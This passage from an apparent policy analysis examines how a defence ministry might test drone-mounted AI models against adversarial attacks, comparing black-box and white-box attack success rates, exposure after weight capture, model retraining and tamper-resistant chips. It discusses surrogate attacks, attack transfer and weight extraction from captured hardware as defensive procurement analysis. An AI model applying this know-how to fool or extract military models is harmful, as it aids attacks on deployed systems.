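| 18 | 65% |
| 24 | 80% |

The black-box figure is defensible if the ministry can tolerate its error. If the ministry can accept an error of up to five percentage points, exposure must stay below two months. If it would buy the drone at any attack success rate up to 40%, the black-box test leads to the right decision as long as exposure stays below eight months.

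The figure is also defensible if the weights add little to the attack. If w were 25% instead of 80%, 18 months of exposure would raise the average only to about 24%. But only a white-box test can show that the weights add little. In research that Raff and colleagues cite, attacks with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks.

Exposure should be measured by the number of sorties flown after the enemy has an attack, because months are a poor measure if the ministry uses the drones unevenly. If half of all sorties take place in the first six months, before the enemy has the weights, the average per sortie is 50%. If only a tenth do, it is 74%. This matters for stockpiled drones, which may fly little for years and then thousands of times in a few weeks.

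An average can also hide a much worse outcome. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the enemy ever gets the weights, but if it does, it has them for 18 months. The expected success rate is 24.5%, close to the black-box score. But the fleet has a 90% chance of facing an average rate of 20% and a 10% chance of facing 65%, and every drone with that model is affected at once. Even 65% understates the risk for a commander planning an attack in the last month, when the rate is 80%. A ministry with other ways to stop trucks can plan around the expected value, but one that depends on this drone should look at the worse outcome.

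### Tests between the two extremes

#### Reporting both figures

The ministry could require the testers to report attack success both with and without the weights. This takes little extra work once they have the model, and the difference between the figures shows how much secrecy reduces attack success. In the 24-month example, a measure that delays the enemy by six months lowers the average by 15 points, so the ministry can compare the price of that measure with the price of more drones.

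The ministry should agree before the test which of the two figures acceptance will depend on, or how many months of exposure to assume. Otherwise, a programme office that wants the drone can quote 20% in its summary and leave 80% for an appendix. The report also has to name the surrogates, and the mixture of similar and dissimilar ones proposed by Cox and Bunzel would be useful here.

#### White-box tests only for equipment that can be lost

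This rule follows Swire's model closely. Testers must have the weights of models on drones, vehicles and munitions that enter enemy territory, but they don't need the weights of a model that stays on the base. The rule is simple to apply, and it avoids reducing the accuracy of server-side models for what may be no benefit.

But models are easier to move than servers. An engineer may compress last year's server model so that it runs on a drone, or an ally may install it in a vehicle. If the server and the drone use versions of the same network, a captured drone gives the enemy a very good surrogate for the server's model. The rule should therefore apply to the model file and closely related models, wherever they run. The rule also doesn't cover theft by hackers or insiders, who can copy a file that never leaves the base.

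#### A black-box pass with a promise to retrain

A ministry could accept the drone on its black-box score if it also pays in advance for a replacement model and tests again after a loss. It can then fly the most accurate model for as long as that model stays secret. This approach suits equipment that the enemy rarely recovers. It would depend on a team that can respond quickly to attacks on the AI, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that the US Department of Defense fund such support teams.

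How well replacing the model works depends on whether attacks on the old model also fool the new one. In the 24-month example, suppose the ministry replaces the model two months after the enemy gets the weights, and the enemy never captures the replacement. If attacks on the old model give the enemy no advantage against the new one, the average falls from 65% to 25%. It falls to 32% with the carry-over that Nasr and colleagues measured for Gmail's network, and only to 59% with the much higher carry-over in the experiments by Shan and colleagues.

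The ministry also has to know when to retest. Aitel (2004) asked Swire, "Do you know if you got hacked today?" The theft of a file can go unnoticed because a copy leaves the original in place. The owner of a reconnaissance drone notices when it goes missing, but can't tell whether its computer survived. Attack drones never come back, so retesting after every loss would mean retesting every day. It would be better to retest after a fixed number of sorties over enemy territory, or sooner if there is a sign of trouble, such as a video of an intact computer in enemy hands. The budget for refreshes also needs protection, because it is easy to cut when nobody has needed one yet.

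#### Credit for protection that testers have attacked

The last design rewards a vendor for locking the computer well. The ministry gives several finished drones to an independent laboratory, which tries to extract the weights, so the ministry doesn't have to take the vendor's word that the lock works. The ministry then shortens the assumed exposure by the delay that the laboratory finds. In the example, a 12-month delay cuts exposure from 18 months to six and the average from 65% to 35%.

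Suppose, however, that attacks designed by querying a locked drone succeed 60% of the time. If the captor can design such attacks during the 12 additional months, the average is 55%, so most of the credit disappears. The laboratory should therefore also measure how well it can fool the drone without opening the lock.

Its failure to open the lock in six months doesn't show that an enemy would need longer, because the enemy may have better equipment, have captured more drones or know of an unpublished flaw in the chip. The ministry should give credit only for a limited period, and return to the white-box figure as soon as anyone demonstrates an attack on that type of chip.
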